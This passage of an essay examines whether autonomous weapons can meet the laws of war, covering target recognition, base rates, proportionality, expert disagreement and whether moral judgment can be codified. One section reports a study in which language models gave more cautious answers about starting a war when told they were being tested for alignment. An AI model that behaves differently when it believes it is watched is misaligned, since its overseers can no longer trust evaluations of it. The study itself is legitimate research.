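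But people still have to label the training images. Someone must decide whether a truck driver in an image was taking a direct part in hostilities, and the image may not show where he was going. If two military lawyers would label him differently, the software will learn whichever answer its makers preferred. After a strike on a real truck, it may be impossible to find out who the driver was, so an army may never discover that its labels were wrong.

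Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, found that states and experts read the laws of war in two ways. Some think an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. Others think the law also requires human beings to make certain evaluations. If they are right, even software that classified people exactly as expert lawyers would is not enough to satisfy the law.

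Common sense is also partly a technological matter. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", meaning that no computer could do it in a practical amount of time, though he added in a footnote that an unexpected breakthrough might change his mind. He gave no proof, and people manage the task at least some of the time, which shows that some physical systems can do it. His suspicion is best treated as another forecast, to be checked against what machines can do.

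### What target recognition does now

Machines are best at recognizing military equipment. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. Researchers have long tested recognition software on standard collections of radar images, such as MSTAR for military vehicles and SSDD for ships. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), recent methods score so highly on these collections that the tests are approaching saturation. Those scores do not measure how often the software would mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a rocket launcher.

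Ordinary camera images are closer to what a small drone would have. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes a test of publicly available models on new military images, taken from the air and the ground, with some objects small or partly hidden. The researchers tested every model as released and again after further training on civilian drone footage. The models had to find only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". The researchers put tanks and military trucks in the same class as cars and buses so that they could evaluate software trained on civilian images, which means a model that labels both a bus and a tank "vehicle" is correct both times. The test is useful for measuring detection, but it cannot show whether a model can tell military targets from civilian ones.

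Some developers think finer distinctions are already feasible. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, works through three scenarios in which AI assists a human operator. In one, wide-area cameras at a camp detect moving objects in the distance. At that range, software can reliably locate the objects but can estimate only roughly what they are, mainly from their size. Once a zoom camera turns towards them, the software can distinguish types of vehicle, recognize children and detect that they are playing. In another, a drone flies closer to an enemy armoured vehicle near a school and detects wounded soldiers, and the AI assistant reports to the operator that there is no valid target.

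These examples illustrate what the developers think current technology can do, and are not test results. If such a system worked reliably, it would have some of the awareness that Sharkey thought was missing. In one example, the software wrongly becomes more confident that a fishing boat is a military vessel because there is a harpoon on board. The display highlights the harpoon, so the operator can see what caused the error. A fully autonomous weapon would have no operator to notice it. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB conclude that a human should remain the final and sole decision-maker.

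There is therefore fairly good evidence that software can find people and vehicles and recognize military equipment under favourable conditions. None of these tests measures how well software distinguishes a fighter from an armed civilian, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities from one who is not. There also seem to be no public error rates from combat. Armies may have better systems than they admit to, but outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy how well those systems work.

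One reply is to let robots attack only objects they can recognize by their physical characteristics, such as tanks and radars. Boulanin and colleagues describe autonomous weapons in general as using sensors and software to match targets to preprogrammed profiles. Article 52 of the Protocol gives this approach some support, because an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use, and a tank normally qualifies by its nature. A delivery truck qualifies only if someone is using it for military purposes, so a profile of its shape would not be enough.

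Restricting the robot to objects that match a list of military profiles would probably avoid many of the worst mistakes, because the robot would no longer have to classify people. Whoever writes the list has already decided what counts as military. The list does not settle every case, however. Destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and destroying a burnt-out tank may not. A tank's crew may also climb out and surrender just as the missile is about to hit.

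### Why 95 percent accuracy may not be enough

Arkin tries to deal with imperfect recognition by letting the robot fire only if its certainty, λ, reaches a threshold. But even a true statement about the software's accuracy can be a poor guide to how certain it should be.

Suppose that software labels people as fighters or civilians and is right 95 percent of the time for both groups. An army uses it in three places with 10,000 people each. The results would be as follows:

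| Share of people who are fighters | Fighters labelled "fighter" | Civilians labelled "fighter" | Chance that someone labelled "fighter" is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | about 16% |

The software is equally accurate in all three places. But when civilians greatly outnumber fighters, even a small error rate among them produces many false identifications. If p is the share of fighters, the chance that a person labelled "fighter" really is one is

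0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

Statisticians call p the base rate. If engineers ignore it and enter the software's 95 percent accuracy as λ, a threshold of 0.9 will let the robot treat everyone labelled "fighter" as an identified target in all three places. In the last one, about five out of six of those people will be civilians, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule that doubt favours civilian status.

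If λ instead takes the base rate into account, the threshold works as intended. Fighters would then have to make up at least 32 percent of the people in the area before a positive result from this software gave a certainty of 0.9. If they made up only 1 percent, the software would need to be right about 99.9 percent of the time to reach the same certainty. Keeping the false alarm rate constant, as radar engineers often design detectors to do, does not solve the problem, because it fixes only the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are false still depends on how many real targets there are.

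The base rate, the share of people in the area who are fighters, has to come from someone who knows the place, because a picture of the person being classified doesn't show it. That person might know that the families fled last week and most of the people still there are fighters, or that farmers will fill the village for the market tomorrow morning. Software could estimate the base rate from past reports, but those reports are useful only if someone checked who the people in them were. The estimate can also go out of date during a single mission.

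The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 95 percent of the time, so it is an objection to treating accuracy as certainty about a target, whether a person or a machine does the classifying.

### Holding fire and choosing the place

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin answers the problem of uncertainty with a "first-do-no-harm" strategy, in which a robot can wait because it need not protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man is armed may be shot.

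This is an advantage, and it fits the law well. The ICRC says the certainty an attacker needs depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision could do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. An attacker has less excuse for firing on weak evidence if no soldier is at risk. But a robot guarding a platoon endangers the platoon by waiting. The right threshold may therefore change when an ambush begins, whereas Arkin's design fixes it before the mission.

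Waiting also helps only if the robot is unsure. If the software is highly confident that a farmer's long-handled hoe is a rifle, his protection depends on someone or something else noticing the error. A second look may not help much, because the hoe will probably look like a rifle both times. In the village where 1 percent are fighters, a second positive result would raise the chance that the man is a fighter from 16 to 78 percent only if the errors on the two looks were independent. An image from a different angle or a report from someone who knows the farmer would be better evidence.

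Arkin concedes that recognizing targets on the spot, and recognizing people who are out of the fight, are "profound technological challenges". He had in mind wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers in narrow, bounded situations. These are the conditions in which fighters are most likely to wear uniforms and civilians are most likely to be away from the fighting. He did not expect ethical robots to be ready for the counterinsurgencies of the time.

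The base-rate formula shows why such limits help. If 99 percent of the people in an area are fighters, the 95 percent classifier is right more than 99.9 percent of the time when it labels someone a fighter. But most of this accuracy comes from the choice of area, since a robot that attacked people there at random would hit a fighter 99 times out of 100. As with the swarm near Bakhmut, the important classification is the one people make when they choose the area.

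They also have to make that decision in advance. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, people who launch an autonomous weapon act on assumptions about what the circumstances will be when it attacks, and may not know exactly what it will hit or when. A family may come back for its goats after the drones have taken off. Someone therefore has to keep watching the area, or the weapon has to stop searching before the information is out of date.

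Even an area with no civilians can contain people whom the law protects. The law forbids attacking an enemy soldier who is unconscious in a trench, or who has thrown down his rifle and raised his hands. Confining the robot to such an area does not protect him. If no person is watching, the robot has to recognize that he is unconscious or surrendering before it strikes.

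## Can excessive civilian harm be calculated?

Suppose the drone's software makes no mistakes of this kind. It has found an enemy ammunition truck and correctly classified everyone nearby, and nobody is surrendering. The explosion will probably kill three farmers working beside the road. Someone or something still has to decide whether three farmers are too many to kill for one truck of ammunition, which better cameras cannot determine.

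### The legal test

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In the Red Cross's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that state practice has made this rule binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states. It therefore also applies to countries that have not ratified the Protocol.

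The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attacker is judged by what he could foresee. If he had good reason to think that a barracks held only soldiers, he has not broken the rule when the bomb also kills a visiting plumber. Whether harm is "excessive" depends on the anticipated advantage, so many deaths can be lawful if that advantage is great enough, and even one can be excessive if the attack is expected to gain almost nothing.

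According to *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a report for the London institute Chatham House, the attacker first identifies the harm that the attack would foreseeably cause, then gives it a weight, and then balances it against the weight of the advantage. Gillard calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate" standard. Just Security quotes a clear case from military manuals, in which bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive.

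The law does not say who should decide how much weight to give civilian harm and military gain. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, gave what has become the usual answer, that the values should be those of a "reasonable military commander". The committee found extreme cases easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because the people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Between these extremes, the attacker has to compare things that have no common unit. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian injuries against military gains in the same way. It also did not expect commanders to agree in every close case, because their training, combat experience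 and national military histories differ.

The committee proposed using the values of the "reasonable military commander", and it expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. A court can apply this standard because it can hear evidence about what commanders would have done, but the standard doesn't give a programmer a number to use. Choosing commanders over lawyers also affects the result, since the committee had just explained that the two groups weigh lives differently.

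The committee left other questions open, including what to count and over what period. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, or one for every 21 sorties. But according to Human Rights Watch figures cited by the committee, almost two thirds of those deaths occurred in twelve incidents. A calculation for the whole campaign could therefore give a very different result from one for a single strike. In another case, the tribunal's judges had suggested that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might together be unlawful. The committee replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them, and that the judges must have meant that all the civilian victims should be weighed against the campaign's goals.

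Arkin's governor assesses each attack separately. If it permits a hundred strikes that are each expected to kill two civilians, the published algorithm does not add up the two hundred expected deaths. The adaptor would not react either, as long as each forecast was accurate.

### The easy problem and the hard one

Arkin had suggested that robots might calculate proportionality better than people can. Sharkey replied that this was true only of what he called the "easy proportionality problem", choosing the weapon and aim that would do the least harm. American forces already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". If one bomb dropped near a school would kill all 200 children there, the software might find another that would kill only 50.

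The "hard proportionality problem" is deciding whether to attack near the school at all. Software that finds the option with fifty deaths cannot determine whether fifty deaths are acceptable. Sharkey thought this decision raised an endless list of questions, such as whether the strike would hurt the army's own aims by turning the local population against it. He called it a qualitative and subjective human decision that responsible commanders should make using their experience and awareness of the situation.

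The governor's design follows the same division. Its weapon routine works on the easy problem, while people answer the hard one before the mission, when they fill in the table and assign the target's necessity score.

Whether this is a weakness depends on how well people can judge in advance. The philosopher Maciek Zając thinks they often can. In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, Zając (2023) divides the assessment into estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage and judging whether the damage is excessive. He argues that different people can do these at different times, and that software can estimate the damage.

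### Estimating the damage

Damage estimation is the most promising part to automate because, as Zając puts it, the software essentially does "physics, not ethics". It predicts how far a blast will reach and whether the building next to a target will collapse. Armies already use such programs, and even many sceptics about autonomous weapons accept that a machine could make these predictions.

A program can't estimate civilian deaths from physics alone. It may predict correctly that a wall will fall, but the number of deaths depends on whether a family is asleep behind it. Information about who is present comes from sensors and intelligence reports, so the program's estimate can be only as accurate as those sources.

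Some deaths also happen long after the explosion. Zając imagines a strike on a bridge that also damages a power plant and cuts off a city's electricity for several days. People die of treatable illnesses because their phones are flat and they cannot call an ambulance. He thinks that attackers must count these deaths, though some lawyers disagree. He proposes that military staff store the locations of essential installations in the weapon's memory and restrict attacks near them. This would prevent many such deaths, but it avoids the need to estimate them. The software couldn't work out from a location how many people would die in a power cut, because that depends on the weather and on how many hospitals have generators.

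People must also decide which harms to include. Gillard counts disease as an injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though it is hard to measure. Maathuis (2026) built a simulation that applies experts' rules about damage and advantage to 54 combinations of circumstances. One version counts only physical harm and another also counts psychological injury, so someone has to choose between them.

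### Assessing the advantage

A program can count destroyed tanks and measure captured ground. According to the Red Cross commentary that Zając quotes, military advantage can consist only of gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. This rules out vaguer benefits, such as frightening the population into surrender by bombing.

The value of a tank is harder to compute because it depends on what the attacker plans to do. Destroying a tank may matter a great deal if it blocks the road an army needs for its main offensive, but much less if the general has picked a different road. The software would need to be given the plan and have some way to assess whether it was sensible, because Zając thinks that the standard of the reasonable commander applies here too. An officer's irrational attachment to a useless hill cannot justify civilian deaths.

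Low-ranking soldiers rarely know how a single shot will affect the war. A tank crew may fire because the enemy tank would otherwise kill them, or because an $80,000 missile is a good trade for a tank worth several million. Zając concludes that a robot doing their job would not need a general's understanding either, and could use a value that someone better informed had given it.

Arkin's necessity score is a value of this kind, and it may often be too high. Zając cites research suggesting that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of the actions they favour.

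### Judging what is excessive

Even an attacker who knows both quantities exactly still has to compare them, and the numbers alone don't determine whether the harm is excessive. Zając asks whether it is permissible to kill three enemy soldiers if two civilians will also die. He thinks it might be in fierce street fighting, where the usual ratio is no better, but that it would be much harder to accept elsewhere.

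The comparison is easiest when there are lives on both sides. Zając describes an American captain in Afghanistan who was under fire with two wounded men. He knew that a mother and her child were in the building the fire came from, and he tried other ways to force the occupants out before he fired missiles at it, killing the mother and child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a country must give the life of one of its soldiers roughly the same weight as the life of one enemy civilian. On this view, the captain's decision was just about acceptable if the two wounded men would otherwise have died. It would not have been acceptable if the building had held two mothers with two children each.

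Few attacks offer such a direct exchange. An army that destroys a radar usually can't say how many of its soldiers it has saved, so Hurka's ratio can't be applied. When the harm is to something other than a life, answers vary even more. Zając suggests that people could reasonably think saving Notre Dame cathedral was worth one life or ten, though nearly everyone would agree that a thousand was too many.

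One response is to sort cases into broad categories. Wright (2012) proposed a seven-step method for choosing targets, and rated both civilian damage and military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Wright considers an attack proportionate if the advantage is substantial and the damage marginal, and disproportionate if those ratings are reversed. If the two ratings match, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając thinks this improves on the legal text alone, but says users must now argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive". He says Arkin's larger table has the same problem.

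Zając thinks most people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive in nearly all circumstances, and that killing one usually is not. Many numbers in between are open to dispute. A programmer can avoid some of these disputes by deciding what the governor should do in cases of doubt. The law of war crimes gives commanders wide discretion, since close cases do not count as violations. But the legal scholar Adil Haque argues that ethics requires soldiers to refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A governor could follow Haque's rule without resolving the disputed cases, because it would block all of them. Its limit for a tank would be close to one civilian death, whereas a governor that blocked only clear violations might allow dozens.

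### Setting the limit before the mission

Zając thinks software cannot judge whether civilian harm is excessive unless it has human-level intelligence and a broad understanding of the world. He therefore looks for ways robots can fight without making that judgment.

The most cautious option is to forbid a robot to attack if it expects more than negligible civilian harm. In Arkin's terms, every target would get a necessity score of 1. Zając expects that robots could still do most fighting at sea and almost all fighting in the air, and could operate on land in places such as deserts and fortified zones. An aircraft could switch to autonomous control in these places and use a pilot for more complicated missions. A robot could also reduce the risk to civilians by doing things too dangerous for a soldier, such as flying close to a target before firing.

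This approach does not require deciding how many lives a tank is worth, which makes it the easiest of Zając's proposals to defend. It still requires a correct estimate of civilian harm, and harm to a shepherd whom the sensors miss would not be counted. An enemy tank crew that knew the rule could also protect itself by parking beside an inhabited house, though the laws of war forbid using civilians as shields. The attacking army would then be under pressure to relax the rule.

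Zając next proposes that commanders decide in advance how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a particular target, such as a bridge. The robot would attack only if its own estimate was below that number. He compares this to pilots carrying out a strike that a general has approved. The general often understands the target's value better than the pilot does, and a desire to complete the mission would not lower the robot's estimate.

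NATO's attack on a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in April 1999 suggests how an ethical governor could help. According to a committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a passenger train reached the bridge while the first bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and this bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that the pilot knew he had hit a train but believed he still had to accomplish his mission. The committee agreed not to recommend an investigation, but its members were divided on whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb.

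Suppose a commander had approved the attack with a limit of two civilian deaths. The expected harm rose in those few minutes, while the value of the bridge stayed the same. A robot that updated its estimate would have held back the second bomb. To make that update, it would have needed to detect that it had hit a passenger train and allow for carriages hidden by the smoke. These are problems of perception and estimation, and solving them doesn't require anyone to weigh lives again.

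The value of a target can change too, and Zając accepts that an advance judgment goes out of date. A rail link that matters to the enemy's supplies will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may be worthless within an hour. A person therefore has to set an expiry time for each approval the robot is given.

Zając's boldest proposal covers whole classes of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying, say, a typical tank in one sector of the front. Robots would then look for tanks there and attack within that limit. Critics call this number a "price tag". American forces have used a related number. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with an expected toll of 30 civilians needed approval from the defense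 secretary or the president. That figure determined who had to approve a strike, while Zając's would authorize the robot to attack.

Zając defends giving every tank the same fixed value by arguing that destroying one nearly always brings some advantage, because it wears down the enemy. The robot would ignore any extra value that a tank had in a particular situation, so it would be more cautious than a soldier who knew about that value. But this holds only if the fixed value really is a minimum. A tank that its crew has abandoned may be worth almost nothing, and Zając concedes that robots will probably fail to recognize some abandoned tanks.

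Suppose a commander thinks a working tank justifies at most four civilian deaths, and one in four of the tanks the robot finds is an undetected wreck. Each attack then has only a 75 percent chance of destroying a working tank, so the limit should be 4 × 0.75 = 3 deaths. Commanders could correct the limit if they knew how many wrecks there were, but that number may rise quickly during a battle.

The lawyers whom Zając cites have more basic objections. Marcus Wagner writes that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Zając agrees that nobody can judge this before the war, but thinks it can be judged a few hours before the attack. He points out that gunners and submariners also have to judge a target before their weapon reaches it. Louise Doswald-Beck says that one can't state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając accepts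 that an exact figure is impossible, but answers that if nobody could identify even a clearly excessive number, commanders and courts couldn't apply the rule.

This is a good reply, but it supports a fixed limit on civilian deaths per target only when that limit is low. People may agree that one death is acceptable for destroying a tank and a hundred is not, yet have no shared reason to choose seven over thirty. Even a low limit becomes harder to accept over a long campaign, in which one death per tank could permit several hundred deaths.

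Daniele Amoroso warns that assigning numerical values to civilian harm would reduce a serious assessment to a mere quantity. Zając compares such values to the formulas doctors use to decide who gets treatment or vaccines first, which few people would want to replace with a local physician's intuition. The comparison is fair with regard to consistency, but health authorities can publish their formulas and answer to the people affected. An army would be setting a limit on deaths among the other side's civilians, who have no say in it, and would probably keep the number secret.

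### Whether experts agree

If experts agreed on how many civilian deaths were excessive, an army could write their answer into the table. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens. Each person read two wartime scenarios and was asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

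The researchers considered a judgment reliable if experts gave similar answers, responded to the factors that matter, and were not swayed by irrelevant influences. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the lay people, did well at responding to the relevant factors. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves.

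The Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. These survey answers do not show which army kills fewer civilians, but they do suggest that the content of a governor's table would depend on which country's officers filled it in.

Two people can be sensitive to the right factors and still disagree widely. One colonel might accept two civilian deaths to kill a junior enemy commander and ten to kill a senior one, while another might accept twenty and a hundred. Both allow five times as many deaths for the more important target, but the second colonel's limits are ten times as high. Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing quantity as a coefficient that one would multiply by the military value to get the permitted number of deaths. He and his colleagues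 had hoped experts would help them find it.

Nearly all experts would presumably accept the pattern in Arkin's table, which allows more civilian harm as military necessity rises. They disagree about the numbers the table leaves blank.

An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgments of proportionality responded to the legally relevant facts but also correlated with their ideological preferences. The correlation does not prove that ideology caused the difference, but two lawyers with the same facts and training might reach different conclusions partly because of their politics.

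In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken found that the wording of a case had very little effect on judges carrying out a proportionality analysis, though they were susceptible to other effects in unrelated decisions. The judges were applying constitutional law, where proportionality means asking whether a government measure restricts a right too much, and they presumably had more time than an officer has during an attack. The result gives some hope that training and a fixed procedure can make each person's judgments more consistent, but people who are individually consistent can still disagree with each other.

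### Tests of language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, are an alternative to a table of limits. A model can produce an answer from a description of an attack, even if nobody has entered a limit for that kind of target. Several recent studies have tested how such models weigh civilian harm.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The share of decisions that complied with the law ranged from 31 percent for a small model to 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations, more than any other category. The small models often authorized strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The leading models made subtler errors, such as misjudging proportionality when a mission had competing objectives.

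The tests took place in January and February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. But a drone that has lost its radio link has to run its model on board, and small models did worst. When the researchers compressed a small model to save memory, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent.

Three experts in military law first turned proportionality into a checklist for comparing expected advantage with expected harm on the basis of past cases. Language models then used the experts' checklists to grade the answers, and all three grading models were also among the models tested. A score of 92 percent therefore means that a model's answers usually satisfied these three experts' checklists. Given how much experts disagreed in Statman and colleagues' study, a different panel might have set some of the criteria differently.

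Models also differ in how many civilian deaths their chosen strikes are expected to cause. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, all now outdated, chose military actions. Strikes on civilian or partly civilian targets carried an average of 17.6 expected civilian deaths when Gemini chose them and 28.4 when LLaMA did. The average across all models rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 later. The rise may be justified, because more may be at stake as a crisis gets worse, but the gap between models is harder to justify. Drinkall points out that by picking a model, an army also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept.

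Irrelevant wording can also have a large effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five factors between low and high, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The added sentence reduced the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3.

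The sentence also changed which factor influenced the answers most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims in the other three. With the sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models, mainly because the probability of success had less effect than before. The average weight on civilian victims barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.88 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

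Starting a war is a different decision from approving a strike, and Chupilkin gave the models no casualty figures. But the sentence contained no information about the war, so it should not have changed the balance between winning and sparing civilians. Anyone testing a model before putting it in a weapon would have to worry that the test had produced the cautious answers.

### What follows from the disagreement

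The findings about experts are a problem for both Arkin and his critics. Someone has to decide how many deaths count as "medium" in Arkin's system, and the experts have no agreed figure. Sharkey wanted to leave the decision to experienced commanders, but the officers in the experiment did not agree with one another either. If real decisions vary as much as their answers did, whether civilians survive an air strike may depend on which officer is on duty.

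A table of limits on civilian harm would treat similar targets in the same way, but a person would still have to set those limits, and the robots would apply that person's judgment in every attack. An unusually permissive person would set permissive limits for the whole army. Human commanders make different errors from one another, which is unfair to the people subjected to the harsher ones but makes an entire campaign less likely to follow the most permissive view.

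The experiment also does not rule out the critics' objection. The participants read descriptions in which the researchers had already picked out the relevant facts. A commander has to notice facts that nobody has listed, and people might be better at this than at choosing a number. Officers who disagree about the exact limit can still agree about extreme cases, since one who would accept five deaths and one who would accept twenty can both refuse to accept two hundred.

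Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Institute, concludes that the law should focus on how an army reaches its decision and how it investigates afterwards. A court can check whether a commander looked for a less harmful weapon or asked who lived in the targeted building, even if it can't say how many deaths would have been excessive. An army could apply the same checks to the people who set a governor's limits.

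De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, three of the researchers behind the experiment, went further in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They argued that disagreement on this scale casts serious doubt on whether experts can give any practical guidance, and suggested approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. Aristotle thought a good person needs practical wisdom, meaning good judgment about action, acquired through experience. On this view, one would ask what a humane and wise commander would do, and give less weight to whether the death toll passed a certain number.

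This helps in some cases, such as explaining what is wrong with an officer who stays within the limit but never considers waiting ten minutes for a school to empty. Armies can also teach it. Statman, who helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code and often lectures to officers, regards the experiment as more useful for education than as a practical guide.

Relying on conscientious commanders helps much less when they disagree. If one would accept five civilian deaths to destroy a bridge and another would accept fifty, both may have searched for alternatives and both may regret the harm. To say that the wiser commander is right, one would need a way to recognize wisdom without already knowing the answer. Experience might provide it if commanders could learn from their mistakes, as doctors do when a patient gets worse. But a commander who kills too many civilians may never find out, because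 the death toll doesn't show how many deaths destroying the bridge could justify.

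## Why do critics say that applying rules requires judgment?

Some philosophers think the difficulty with proportionality is typical of moral rules, even though "excessive" is a vaguer word than most. In their view, people cannot write a set of moral rules so complete that a machine would always get the right answer by applying them mechanically. A governor with better constraints would therefore still make mistakes, though in different cases.

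### The argument from codifiability

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a precise version of this objection in 2015. Many objections to autonomous weapons concern faults that engineers might one day fix, such as poor target recognition. Purves and his colleagues wanted one that would hold however good the technology became. John Danaher sets out their argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in three steps:

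1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Moral judgment would be codifiable if someone could state it fully as a list of principles that a machine could apply to get the right answer in every case. Purves and his colleagues spend little time arguing that a machine needs such a list. They think it does because people build robots by giving them step-by-step instructions.

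Even if the argument is sound, an army might still be allowed to use a weapon that lacks moral judgment. To rule this out, Purves and his colleagues rely on just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight. They take it to require that those who fight be moral agents, able to recognize moral reasons and act on them. Their separate objection is that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if it always did the right thing.

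### Why moral judgment might not fit into rules

The claim that moral judgment cannot be codified comes mainly from John McDowell's 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". McDowell took from Aristotle the idea that generalizations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thought that any code, however subtle, would run into cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

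Suppose a commander forbids drones to attack anything within 100 metres of a hospital. The enemy then parks a rocket launcher in the hospital yard and fires at a town, so the commander adds an exception for launchers that are firing. The next day the launcher is firing again, but nurses are carrying patients out past it, and he needs an exception to the exception. McDowell's claim implies that the commander will never finish adding exceptions. Each time, he has to see that the rule gives the wrong answer before he can change it, so that insight can't come from the rule.

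McDowell's appeal to what seems plausible to "an unprejudiced eye" is not a proof, because a list of exceptions could be very long and still come to an end. But experience mostly supports him. The ICRC's experts worked for years on what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities and still could not describe every relevant factor in the abstract. John Stuart Mill believed that a single principle underlies all of morality, but he accepted that practical rules of conduct will always have exceptions.

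The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further. He defends moral particularism, the view that good moral judgment does not depend on general principles at all, because the same fact can count differently in different situations. A superior's order usually gives a soldier a reason to obey. But if the order is to shoot prisoners, a particularist can say that it gives him no reason, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. Many philosophers reject particularism, but McDowell's more modest claim would be enough to support the argument against codifiability.

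Immanuel Kant noticed a related problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To apply a rule, one has to recognize that a case falls under it. One could write another rule for recognizing such cases, but then one would have to recognize when that rule applies, and so on without end. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions, and that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in using them. His argument shows that nobody can apply rules by means of rules alone, but not that only a human being can end the series. People end it by recognizing some things directly, and a program that has learned to recognize trucks can also do so without a written definition of a truck.

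Purves and his colleagues think moral judgment requires something beyond rules, but they leave open whether that is consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's reactions to particular cases until they fit together. They think a computer can have none of these, and they cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus argued that a computer works from a list of separate instructions, which could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. For example, an experienced sergeant may sense that a street is dangerous before she can say why. Perhaps no children are playing outside, or a shop has closed early. If she can't identify the signs she is responding to, a programmer can't turn them into instructions.

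### Machines that learn from examples

Danaher's main reply is that a programmer may not need the list, because a machine can work out its own principles from many sample cases. The sergeant could label thousands of recordings of streets as safe or dangerous without explaining her answers. Danaher also mentions brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a human brain in a computer, though he says this technique is in its infancy.

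Purves and his colleagues expected critics to object that their premises might be false. They answered that the premises, if true, hold for all future machines and "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Danaher finds it plausible that moral judgment is not codifiable but is not certain, and he warns that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproven.

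Later developments have supported that warning. Language models now do many things that nobody could write complete instructions for. In Li and colleagues' 2026 test, the best model's decisions about attacks usually satisfied the checklists of three experts in military law, although its developers had not written a rule for each scenario.

The reply also shows that "codifiable" is ambiguous. It can mean that people are able to write the rules down. McDowell makes a reasonable case that they can't, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need them to. It can also mean that some program would give the right answers, even if it consisted of billions of numbers that nobody could read as a moral code. A machine does need morality to be codifiable in this sense, but McDowell's argument gives no reason to think that it isn't. The argument works only if "codifiable" means the same thing in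 both premises, and neither meaning makes both of them plausible.

Someone could still argue that a machine that always gave the right answers would lack real judgment because it was not conscious. That may be true, but the objection would then be about consciousness and would no longer depend on the difficulty of writing rules.

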